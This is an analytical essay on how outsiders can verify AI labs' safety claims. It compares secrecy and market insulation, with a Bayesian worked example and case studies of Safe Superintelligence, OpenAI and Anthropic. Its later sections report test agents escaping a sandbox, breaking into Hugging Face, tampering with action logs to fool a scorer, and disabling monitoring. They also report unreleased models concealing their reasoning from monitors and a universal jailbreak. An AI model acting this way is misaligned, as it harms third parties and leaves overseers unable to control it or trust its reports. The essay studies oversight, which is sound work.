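# Secrecy, freedom from market pressure, and the verification of an AI lab's safety claims

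## What it takes to check a safety claim from outside

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence publish policies, test results and reports about the safety of their systems. These cover dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. The people who rely on these statements, from legislators and insurers to ordinary users, mostly work outside the companies and have little evidence of their own. Their position is worse when a company sells no products or keeps its most capable model for its own staff.

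Suppose a developer announces that its newest model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The model runs only on the developer's computers, and the developer's employees wrote the tests, ran them and chose which results to publish. The announcement may well be true, but an outsider needs evidence that did not come through the developer to check it. How much of that evidence exists depends on how much the developer withholds and whether it has to offer anything to paying customers. A lab can be safe even if no outsider can know it, so whether it is safe is a separate question from whether outsiders can tell.

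### Claims, secrecy and insulation

A *safety claim* is a developer's statement that a system, or the way the developer builds and uses it, keeps a named risk below a stated level. The announcement about biological weapons nearly meets this definition. Much of what companies publish is vaguer. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded solely to build a safe AI far more capable than people, promises on its website to advance capabilities while "making sure our safety always remains ahead". That sentence specifies neither a risk nor a level, so a checker would have to supply both before testing it.

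*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, defines *verification* as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For closed labs, a stricter definition is more useful, one that requires evidence the party making the claim does not control. A test that an outsider designs and runs on the real system meets this requirement, but a company's own test log does not, even if its staff kept it honestly.

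*Secrecy* means withholding information about systems, methods, tests or incidents from outsiders. Companies often have decent reasons for it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold details of how an attacker might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because publishing them could help the attacker. *Market insulation* is freedom from the need to sell products or earn revenue in the near term. Patient investors, a government budget or an endowment can provide it. Safe Superintelligence presents market insulation as a safety measure in its own right.

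Secrecy and insulation from market pressure can each occur without the other, though people tend to conflate them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. IBM got 95 and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, got 14, though both sell their models. Among organisations with other sources of money, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its OLMo language models along with their training data and code. Safe Superintelligence was at the opposite extreme in August 2026. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, described two years without revenue, a product or any public research, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion.

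| | Discloses a lot | Discloses little |
|---|---|---|
| Sells products | IBM (95 out of 100 from Wan and colleagues) | xAI (14 out of 100) |
| Sells no products | Allen Institute for AI | Safe Superintelligence, as of August 2026 |

Companies in the top row vary widely in openness, so having customers does not determine how open a company is. The kind of customer may matter more. Wan and colleagues found that firms selling mainly to other businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) disclosed considerably more than firms selling to consumers or to both. But this openness still falls short of verification. The index covers training data and energy use as well as risk, and companies that published risk evaluations often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that developers of the most capable models rarely report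 results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as fairness and safety.

A single company can also fall into two cells at once. It may sell one model and document it at length while its own engineers use a stronger one that nobody outside has seen. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect this to become more common. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a model that can do part of their work helps the leading company extend its lead, and the company may gain more from using such a model than from selling access to it. Stix and colleagues suggest that some systems could stay internal for as long as they are in use.

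### Who might notice a false claim

The closest thing to measured evidence on who uncovers hidden problems comes from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, searched roughly 800 press articles per case to find who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, the Securities and Exchange Commission (the US stock-market regulator) 7 percent and shareholders 3 percent. The people whose job was to look for fraud did not do especially well. In the most famous case, Enron, Dyck, Morse and Zingales credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. All of these companies had published accounts, and most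 had products that strangers could buy, so outsiders had more to start from than they do with a closed AI lab.

**Customers** see how a product performs on their own work. They start scrutinizing it when they buy it and continue as renewal approaches, so they find out fairly fast if a coding assistant writes broken code or a chatbot invents court cases. They seldom test for loss of control. A law firm has no reason to spend money finding out whether a model would sabotage its maker's research, and it could hardly find out through an ordinary customer account. Buyers also cannot reward precautions they cannot see. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection, in which a market drives out quality that buyers cannot observe. A careless developer can make much the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety work.

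**Independent red-teamers** deliberately try to make a system fail, to provoke behaviour that customers have no reason to look for. They can start when a product goes on sale, or earlier if the developer invites them. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Red-teamers who have only the public product cannot tell whether the developer softened or left out bad results from its own tests. Those the developer invites usually work under a private contract, and the developer has a large say in the timing, the scope and what they may publish.

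Brundage and colleagues expect public products to become less informative. Developers may keep dangerous systems in-house, or offer versions with fewer safeguards only to selected customers. They may also publish less to avoid helping attackers. Systems in which several models work together are harder to understand from their final output, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test.

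**Regulators** can obtain documents that customers and reporters cannot, provided that a statute gives them the power and they know whom to ask. They often act because a release is coming. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI at first limited its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what it could do. If nobody intends to release a model, there is no release date to prompt regulators to act. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also describes a circular problem. To show that a system falls under its authority, a regulator needs facts such as the computing power used in training, but it often cannot compel a company to disclose them until it has shown that authority.

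**Journalists** need a lead, such as a leaked document, a visible failure or a public promise whose wording has changed. They have an incentive to pursue one. Dyck and colleagues found that reporters who broke a fraud story were more likely to move to a better job than comparable colleagues. They also found that the media's share of exposures rose from 13 to 24 percent when they weighted the cases by the size of fines and settlements. Reporters are mostly drawn to big scandals. They can establish that a company dropped a commitment, but whether an unreleased model would deceive its operators is a technical question that they can't answer without access to the model.

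**Investors** examine a lab most closely when they are deciding whether to put money in. They can ask for accounts and demonstrations, and sometimes they get to use the model. They want to know whether the company will be worth more later, which overlaps with safety only in part, since much of the damage from a serious accident would fall on other people. Once they have invested, they have little reason to publicise bad news. In August 2026 a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of Safe Superintelligence's backers, announced early access to an unnamed model and called it the most important release of the year. 机器之心 took the model to be Safe Superintelligence's, but the public learned only that an investor was impressed. In the fraud data, shareholders exposed 3 percent of cases and lenders none. Short sellers have a much better motive to expose problems because they profit when a share price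 falls, but they need publicly traded shares to bet against, and a privately held lab has none.

**Departing staff** have seen the most, and they can speak out even if the lab has not launched a product. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several researchers who had worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly within about a week in February 2026, some with warnings. Outsiders learn from such a warning that an informed person is worried, but they seldom get records they can check. An employee who saw only one team's work may also be wrong about the rest.

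Employees who speak up also risk retaliation. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82 percent of the named employees alleged that their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards made employees much more likely to come forward. Under US law, people who reveal fraud against the government receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. In healthcare, where such fraud is common, employees exposed 41 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. There is no comparable reward for reporting that a lab's test for loss of control was badly designed.

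### What disappears when nothing is released

Kwon and Casper distinguish external deployment, where customers or the public can use a system, from *internal deployment*, where a system does real work but only within the organisation that built it. Releasing a system keeps giving outsiders information, regardless of what the company chooses to disclose. The public learns that the system exists, users complain, researchers examine it, reporters write about it and competitors look for weaknesses. Without a release, outsiders depend on what the company decides to tell them.

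The comparison also gives reasons to doubt that tests of a public product apply to internal versions of it. The public version normally comes with training to refuse harmful requests, content filters and an interface with limited permissions. Inside the lab, employees may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and they may let it write to experimental code or launch training runs. They can also change its instructions or connect it to other AI systems that it directs with little human supervision. Two systems built from the same model can therefore carry quite different risks, and red-teamers who found nothing wrong with the public one would have learned little about the internal one.

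An assessment can also go out of date. Customers want stable software, so commercial developers release distinct versions, which testers can examine and name in a report. An internal system does not need distinct versions, so engineers can retrain it on the company's own code one week and give it new tools the next, or split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes daily through February. By March the assessment may no longer describe the system, even though no single change seemed important enough to report.

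Kwon and Casper argue from the structure of the situation, supported by company statements and legal texts, and have not counted how many problems each signal has caught. Their statement that internal deployment generates no external signals is a little too strong, since staff still leave and talk, and an accident inside may have effects outside. They even treat whistleblowers as perhaps the only reliable source on violations. Their general point still holds. Release is also only one possible trigger for scrutiny. They point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before they test a drug, let alone sell it.

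### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard arithmetic for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can help an outsider judge how much to believe a safety claim that nobody has tested. The outsider compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. Here the belief is that a lab is safe, and the evidence is a safety claim that nobody has shown to be false.

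All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose an insulated lab is safe with probability 0.70, and a commercial lab, which is under more pressure, with probability 0.55. An unsafe lab of either kind claims to be safe with probability 0.9. No outsider ever tests the insulated lab's claim, but outside tests discredit 60 percent of commercial labs' false claims. Suppose also that safe labs always say they are safe and that tests never discredit a true claim. The calculation is easier to follow with a thousand labs of each kind.

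| Out of 1,000 labs | Insulated, never tested | Commercial, tested by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, and say so | 700 | 550 |
| Unsafe, but claim to be safe | 270 of 300 | 405 of 450 |
| False claims still standing | 270 | 162 |
| All claims still standing | 970 | 712 |
| Share of standing claims that are true | 700 / 970 = 0.72 | 550 / 712 = 0.77 |

In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given that":

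P(safe | claim stands) = P(safe) / [P(safe) + P(unsafe) × P(claim stands | unsafe)]

Before hearing either lab's safety claim, an outsider gives the insulated lab a 0.70 probability of being safe and the commercial lab 0.55. The insulated lab's claim raises its probability only to 0.72, because an unsafe lab in its position would nearly always make the same claim. The commercial lab's claim raises its probability to 0.77, so that claim deserves slightly more belief. For the two claims to be equally believable, insulation would have to raise the first lab's starting probability from 0.70 to about 0.75.

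The result depends heavily on the catch rate, the share of false claims that outside tests expose. The example sets this rate at 60 percent, and the commercial lab keeps its advantage only while the rate stays above roughly 48 percent. Real scrutiny may well catch a smaller share. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the share of corporate frauds that come to light by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies, and its former clients had to find new auditors and came under general suspicion. The paper compares how often frauds that had begun before the collapse surfaced at these companies and at others, assuming that both groups had been equally dishonest beforehand. Its best estimate is that about one third of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95 percent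 confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. This estimate is an upper bound, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds too.

If the example used one third instead of 60 percent, belief in the commercial lab would fall to 0.67, below the insulated lab's 0.72. Accounting fraud differs from a false statement about a model, so the one-third figure is at best a rough guide, but it suggests that 60 percent is generous.

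The catch rate also differs from risk to risk. Customers might expose nearly every false claim about reliability but almost none about loss of control. If outside tests can't catch any false claims about a risk, belief in the commercial lab's claim drops to about 0.58, and outsiders learn nothing about that risk from the fact that the lab sells products.

The example's other important assumption is that both labs are equally likely to claim safety when they are unsafe. Someone who favours insulation could reasonably object that a lab with no sales to protect has less reason to lie, or to fool itself. If an unsafe insulated lab claimed safety only half the time, an outsider's belief that the lab was safe would be 0.82 after the claim. The insulated lab's claim would be more credible than the other lab's as long as that rate stayed below about 69%. But an outsider has no obvious way to measure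 a closed lab's candour, and may end up taking the lab's word for that as well.

### Does the market corrupt claims or expose them?

One hypothesis is that market pressure makes safety claims less reliable. A company with a launch date has a reason to hurry the people who could delay it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. If competition is the cause, a lab free of it should keep its promises better and make fewer false claims. In the example, this argument concerns the starting probabilities and candour.

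The opposing hypothesis is that market exposure increases the rate at which false claims are caught. Selling a product gives access to people who have no obligation to the developer, and the Arthur Andersen episode suggests that closer scrutiny by more people uncovers more. If so, false claims should last longer in closed organisations and surface by accident, through a defector or after a forced inspection. The two hypotheses are compatible, since commercial pressure could make false claims more common and also expose them sooner. The review of weakened protocols fits both, because the companies weakened their protocols and outsiders noticed.

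Closed research predates AI, and some of its record is now public. The US nuclear weapons laboratories and the Soviet biological weapons programme worked in secret and had no customers. Theranos, the blood-testing company, also kept its methods secret but had strong commercial reasons to look successful. An insulated lab's reports of few failures support the first hypothesis only if someone outside the lab's control was able to check them.

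## A lab with no product: Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when he joined a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. In June 2024, he started a company with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Fortune, 2024). They named it Safe Superintelligence Inc., or SSI, after the only thing it plans to build. The company promises on its website that "safety, security, and progress are all insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

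### The record to November 2026

FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a profile by a forecasting firm, lists three rounds of funding. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, then $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. The third round was a July 2026 investment by the chipmaker Nvidia, which FutureSearch puts at $5 billion, though neither SSI nor Nvidia has disclosed the amount. SSI has roughly 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so if the $8 billion total is right, it has raised about $160 million per employee. The small staff also means that very few people could blow the whistle.

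Gross, one of the founders, was chief executive until mid-2025, when he left for Meta and Sutskever took over the job. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether a co-founder would leave a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Meta had offered to buy SSI, that he had refused, and that Gross "in some sense said yes" and received a lot of cash as a result. He added that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta. That explanation is plausible, but doubts about the research would also explain the departure, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

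Nvidia and SSI announced their partnership on 27 July 2026. SSI gets access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of computing systems, and expects to have ten times its present computing power. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI meant to reach that level within 12 months.

Rumours of a release followed in August. Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides and an investor in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI's first model would come out that month. 机器之心 also reported an unverified tip that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its initial training. According to Globes, SSI had apparently found a way for a model to update its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while reading a document.

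According to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026), SSI had released no model, product, paper, public demonstration or API as of 26 November 2026. The company's updates page listed only funding rounds, leadership changes and deals for computing power. It listed no outside testing and no safety framework, meaning a policy on which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do about the results.

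### What the company has claimed about safety

SSI's safety claims fit in a short table. Some come from its website, some from Sutskever's interview with Patel, and one from the Nvidia announcement.

| Claim | Where SSI made it | Evidence an outsider has |
|---|---|---|
| Safety "always remains ahead" of capabilities | Website | None. SSI has published no measure of either |
| SSI works on safety and capabilities "in tandem" | Website | None. Nobody outside knows how it divides its staff or computing power |
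| Short-term commercial pressure does not affect its safety work | Website | It sells nothing. What its investors and suppliers ask of it is private |
| It has enough computing power to convince "anyone else" that its approach is correct | Interview, November 2025 | No paper or demonstration a year later, though Nvidia was willing to invest |
| It would release even a superintelligence gradually | Interview, November 2025 | None until there is a first release |
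| It is striving for an AI that cares for sentient life | Interview, November 2025 | An argument for the goal, with no experiment |
| Its research direction is meant to produce "robustly aligned" AI | Nvidia announcement, July 2026 | None. The companies published no definition and no test |

Like the promise that safety "always remains ahead", the other statements name no particular risk or level, so none is a full safety claim. The claim about insulation is the closest to checkable, but an outsider can confirm only that SSI has no customers, not that this benefits safety.

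"Robustly aligned" sounds the most technical. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals that people intended for it, and robustly aligned if it keeps doing so in unfamiliar situations. In the announcement, NVIDIA (2026) wrote that SSI had spent two years on research "to unlock a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". This describes the goal of the research, so it would be true even if every system SSI has built so far were badly misaligned.

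Sutskever had used the same phrase in the interview to describe an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier to build than an AI that cared only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient. He compared this to human empathy for animals, which he thinks arises because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so an AI with this goal might not leave humans in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion. Anyone testing whether an SSI model was robustly aligned would therefore first have to ask what it was supposed to be aligned to.

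He also hinted at how SSI's research might help. He suggested that models learn human values in a fragile way, and that this may be one example of how they generalise much less reliably than people do. A model that generalised as people do might keep its grasp of human values in new situations. He acknowledged that this idea is unproven. He called such questions "still unanswerable" and described SSI's work as an attempt that might or might not succeed, whereas the claims on the website are much more confident.

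### What Nvidia saw

According to the announcement, Nvidia invested after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". This is the only known time SSI has cited an outsider's look at its work. The companies did not disclose who examined the research, what they saw or what they concluded.

A chip supplier about to invest would want to know whether SSI's results improve as it adds computing power, and whether its methods run well on Vera Rubin. It would probably ask how easily a rival could copy the work, and it might check SSI's protection against theft, since theft would hurt the investment. Like other investors, it has much less reason to spend weeks finding out whether a trained system would deceive its operators. In the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs and looked forward to new ones on Nvidia's hardware,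 but did not mention safety.

Nvidia also had much to gain from the deal. Globes thought it likely that SSI would repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, so Nvidia was taking a customer from a competitor. Nvidia may also have already owned part of the company it was assessing. Mathew reported in *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever’s SSI*, citing one unnamed source, that Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had both invested by April 2025.

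Nvidia may also have a competing interest. Globes suggested that AI companies might need fewer processors if models could learn as they read. That would give Nvidia a strong reason to want to see SSI's research early, but one unrelated to whether the research is safe.

The arithmetic used earlier for untested claims also applies to Nvidia's investment. Nvidia would probably have invested about as readily in unsafe research as in safe research, provided it looked likely to work. Its investment is therefore reasonable evidence that SSI has something promising, but almost no evidence that SSI is safe. Investors also put large sums into Theranos, another secretive company, and this did not prove that its blood tests worked. Press coverage can also inflate an endorsement like Nvidia's. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported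 that Nvidia had credited SSI with several significant research milestones, but the announcement mentions none.

### The case for insulation

Sutskever told Patel that companies in the market have to take part in a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, while a lab outside it can "come out only when we are ready, and not before". This is only part of the case for insulating a lab from market pressure.

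The first benefit is more time for testing. A launch date limits how long testers can work. If they find a serious flaw in the last week, the company has to choose between an expensive delay and a hurried repair. A lab with no launch date can keep testing. It can also abandon a model, which is very hard for a company that has promised the model to customers and needs the income.

Insulation from the market also leaves a lab more computing power and staff time for research. Defending SSI's ability to compete with only the $3 billion it had raised by then, Sutskever pointed out that rivals spend much of their computing power on inference, or running finished models for users. They also need engineers and salespeople, and their researchers have to work on product features. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever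 answered that larger companies split their research among many projects. The same reasoning would apply to safety researchers, since a product launch can easily take up their time. SSI's staff could therefore spend more of their time on safety, though nobody outside the company knows whether they do.

Secrecy also affects rivals. Patel suggested that once one company released a much better kind of AI, others would see how to build it. Sutskever doubted this, but thought they would learn "that something different is possible, and that is information", and would start trying to work it out. A lab that says nothing delays that race and keeps dangerous methods away from people who would misuse them. For researchers who believe they have found a route to far more capable AI, this is probably the best reason for silence. But some information has leaked from SSI. If the August rumours were accurate,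 competitors learned from them that continual learning was the thing to work on, while the public learned next to nothing about safety.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 is one documented case for judging how much commercial pressure harms safety work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards. With six hours of expert red-teaming, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing the safeguards to reach the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But the institute could not properly test that version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

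A fixed launch date, a disagreement about access, or a staff shortage at the institute would each explain the missing check. The outside review mentioned earlier, which found leading companies quietly backing away from their safety protocols, makes commercial pressure a more likely explanation. Neither case shows how much safety work suffers, and neither allows a comparison, because nobody has run the same tests at a lab insulated from commercial pressure.

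GPT-5.5 also complicates the case for insulating labs from market pressure. An outsider found the jailbreak, OpenAI had to respond, and a journalist was able to report that no independent party had checked the fix. If SSI had a model with the same flaw today, the public would probably not hear about the flaw or any attempt to fix it.

### Pressure without customers

SSI's promise covers only "short-term" commercial pressures. Long-term pressure remains, because people who bought shares at a valuation of $32 billion need the company to become worth considerably more. When Patel asked how it would make money, Sutskever said that SSI was concentrating on research and that the answer "will reveal itself". Investors have accepted this so far. Globes reported in August 2026 that some of SSI's investors, among whom it listed Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia, were pressing Sutskever to show progress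 towards a product. But it prefaced the claim with "it is estimated" and gave no source, so the report deserves little weight.

FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that about $8 billion gives SSI enormous room to ignore the market. Both accounts could be right, because that much money lets SSI go years without launching anything, but the more it raises, the more its investors will eventually expect.

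Meta's offer shows how much the arrangement depends on one person. If Sutskever had accepted, SSI's researchers would have worked for one of the largest commercial AI developers. SSI's founding statement contains no rule against a later sale.

SSI also depends on the market for computing power. It relied mainly on Google's chips and is now making what Sutskever called a "big bet" on Nvidia's. Both suppliers are reportedly shareholders, and Google also competes with SSI by developing its own AI models. A lab that needs ten times as much computing power within a year has to stay on good terms with its supplier and wait for new hardware on a schedule it doesn't control. The Nvidia deal also includes joint work on Nvidia's current and future systems, drawing on SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI", which makes Nvidia look rather like SSI's first customer as well as an investor.

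The most serious objection is that SSI, according to its own website, plans "to advance capabilities as fast as possible". Having no customers removes one reason to hurry, but a lab that wants to be among the first to build superintelligence still has a strong one. Sutskever expects several developers to get there at roughly the same time.

### Sutskever on gradual release

SSI describes itself as a "straight-shot" lab, meaning it aims directly for superintelligence without selling weaker systems first. In November 2025 Patel asked whether that was still the plan, and Sutskever said "Maybe". He saw merit in staying out of day-to-day competition, but said SSI might change course because building superintelligence could take a long time (he guessed 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person does) and because there was great value in having the best AI out in the world where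 people could see it.

Later in the conversation he went further, saying he had come to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans. He argued that people, including most of those who work on AI, find powerful AI very hard to imagine, and that reading about it is no substitute for seeing it. Once they see it, he predicted, AI companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety, and governments and the public will want to act. He also expects fierce competitors to start working together on safety. If he is right, a lab that hides its best system is withholding something that would make others more careful.

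Patel had a different argument for release. Aeroplanes crash far less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find. He attributed both improvements mostly to engineers fixing failures that occurred in real use. He could think of no field in which people had made a product safe mainly by thinking about it. Sutskever did not dispute this. He replied that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, and that the question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door". He compared a new superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He said its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

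This is a real but limited concession. It means that nobody could finish the work inside the lab, but Sutskever was talking mainly about the public getting used to AI and the AI learning its job. He did not promise that outsiders could look for SSI's mistakes while its systems were still weak. A gradual release could begin with a model that is already more capable than anything outsiders have examined. FutureSearch expects SSI to match the leading models around June 2030 without having shown the public anything before then, though that forecast rests largely on how quiet the company has been so far.

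If the released model kept learning, tests of it would go out of date, as they do for internal systems that engineers keep changing. After six months of work in hospitals or software companies, separate copies might have learned quite different things. Outsiders would have to keep testing the copies, and SSI would have to grant access each time.

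## Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have the paying customers, outside testers and press attention that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) lacks. Anthropic has also listed its shares on Nasdaq, so short sellers can now bet against it. But both companies have unreleased models that are stronger than any they sell. An outsider checking a claim about one of those models starts with little more information than someone examining SSI, although a large company with customers and contractors accidentally reveals more.

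### The debate over keeping models inside

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, that many employees of the two companies no longer thought it safe to release their most powerful models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions described models that were far more capable than the public ones and that researchers found difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some people wanted to stop training new ones.

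A company could keep a model internal and still earn money from it. Under one version of the idea, outsiders would get access only through products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics or business, and could not test the model directly.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The reply did not explain how OpenAI controls models it has not released. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed unreleased models directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security work.

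Anthropic is right about this. Keeping a model from customers does a great deal to prevent them from misusing it, but much less to prevent the model from acting against its operators, who still use it, often with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a customer would get. Withholding the model would also remove most outside scrutiny. Employees who oppose release on safety grounds have a reason to accept that loss if, as some told Mills, they fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

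The report is good evidence that the debate is real, since so many people described it. It is weaker evidence about the models, because none of the sources gave their names or published test results, and because a rumour that a company's models are too powerful to sell can help its reputation for research.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, AI systems that take actions on computers with little human direction. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards used in its products. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release led the effort.

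On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in, that it had informed the police, and that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI did not know either. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, staff traced the attack to their own agents on 20 July, and the company publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Reuters' sources, cited in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, said the companies first made contact on 20 July, so the earlier message may have gone through ordinary customer support.

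OpenAI then asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. The groups published their analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Several statements in OpenAI's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) look different in light of what came later.

| What OpenAI first said | What came out later | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| The agents got out of a "highly isolated environment" and into Hugging Face | They had also used accounts on four other outside services | OpenAI's update of 28 July |
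| OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally | The alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI's report of 26 August |
| The agents broke in to get the test's solutions | They could already produce answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it | The analysis by METR and Redwood Research |
| The stronger model was a "pre-release" one | OpenAI had never intended to release it | OpenAI's update of 28 July |

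The third row matters most for safety. METR and Redwood found that the agents put nearly all their effort into persuading the automatic scorer that they had earned their answers honestly, including a large project to tamper with records of their own actions. Developers rely on such records when they declare a model safe. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, which makes the attack sound overly diligent. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and around 700 of those agents joined the attack.

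They could do this work because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI also limited the study to the week of 7 to 13 July. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how much the wording encouraged the agents' behavior.

One of the victims, which had good detection of its own and was willing to publish, uncovered the intrusion. The groups that usually scrutinise a lab (customers, invited red-teamers, regulators, reporters and investors) had no view of the test, and the staff who ran it did not realise what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, had told Reuters that the agents had also got into something belonging to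 one of its customers. If the agents had kept to OpenAI's own computers, there would have been no victim to report the intrusion. OpenAI's alert might still have led its staff to discover what had happened, but it is unclear whether the public would have heard about it.

OpenAI's disclosure also prompted its competitors to look for similar incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that Meta had made a similar admission. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that its earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. He also noted that an OpenAI team had seen unauthorised communication between agents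 in late May, but no one had escalated it.

Casar's letter shows how little a legislator can get from a lab by asking. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. Anthropic agreed to let METR review the incidents, which may produce evidence from outside the company's control, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and decided what to hand over.

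Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called its promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replied that every major lab has identified the same problem, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Unlike a letter, a lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents. But Bonta also relied on OpenAI's own publications, including an October statement that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that he would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published nothing.

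### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic publishes *risk reports*, which give its arguments and evidence about how dangerous its models are. It issued the first, *Risk Report* (2026), in February. The second, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July.

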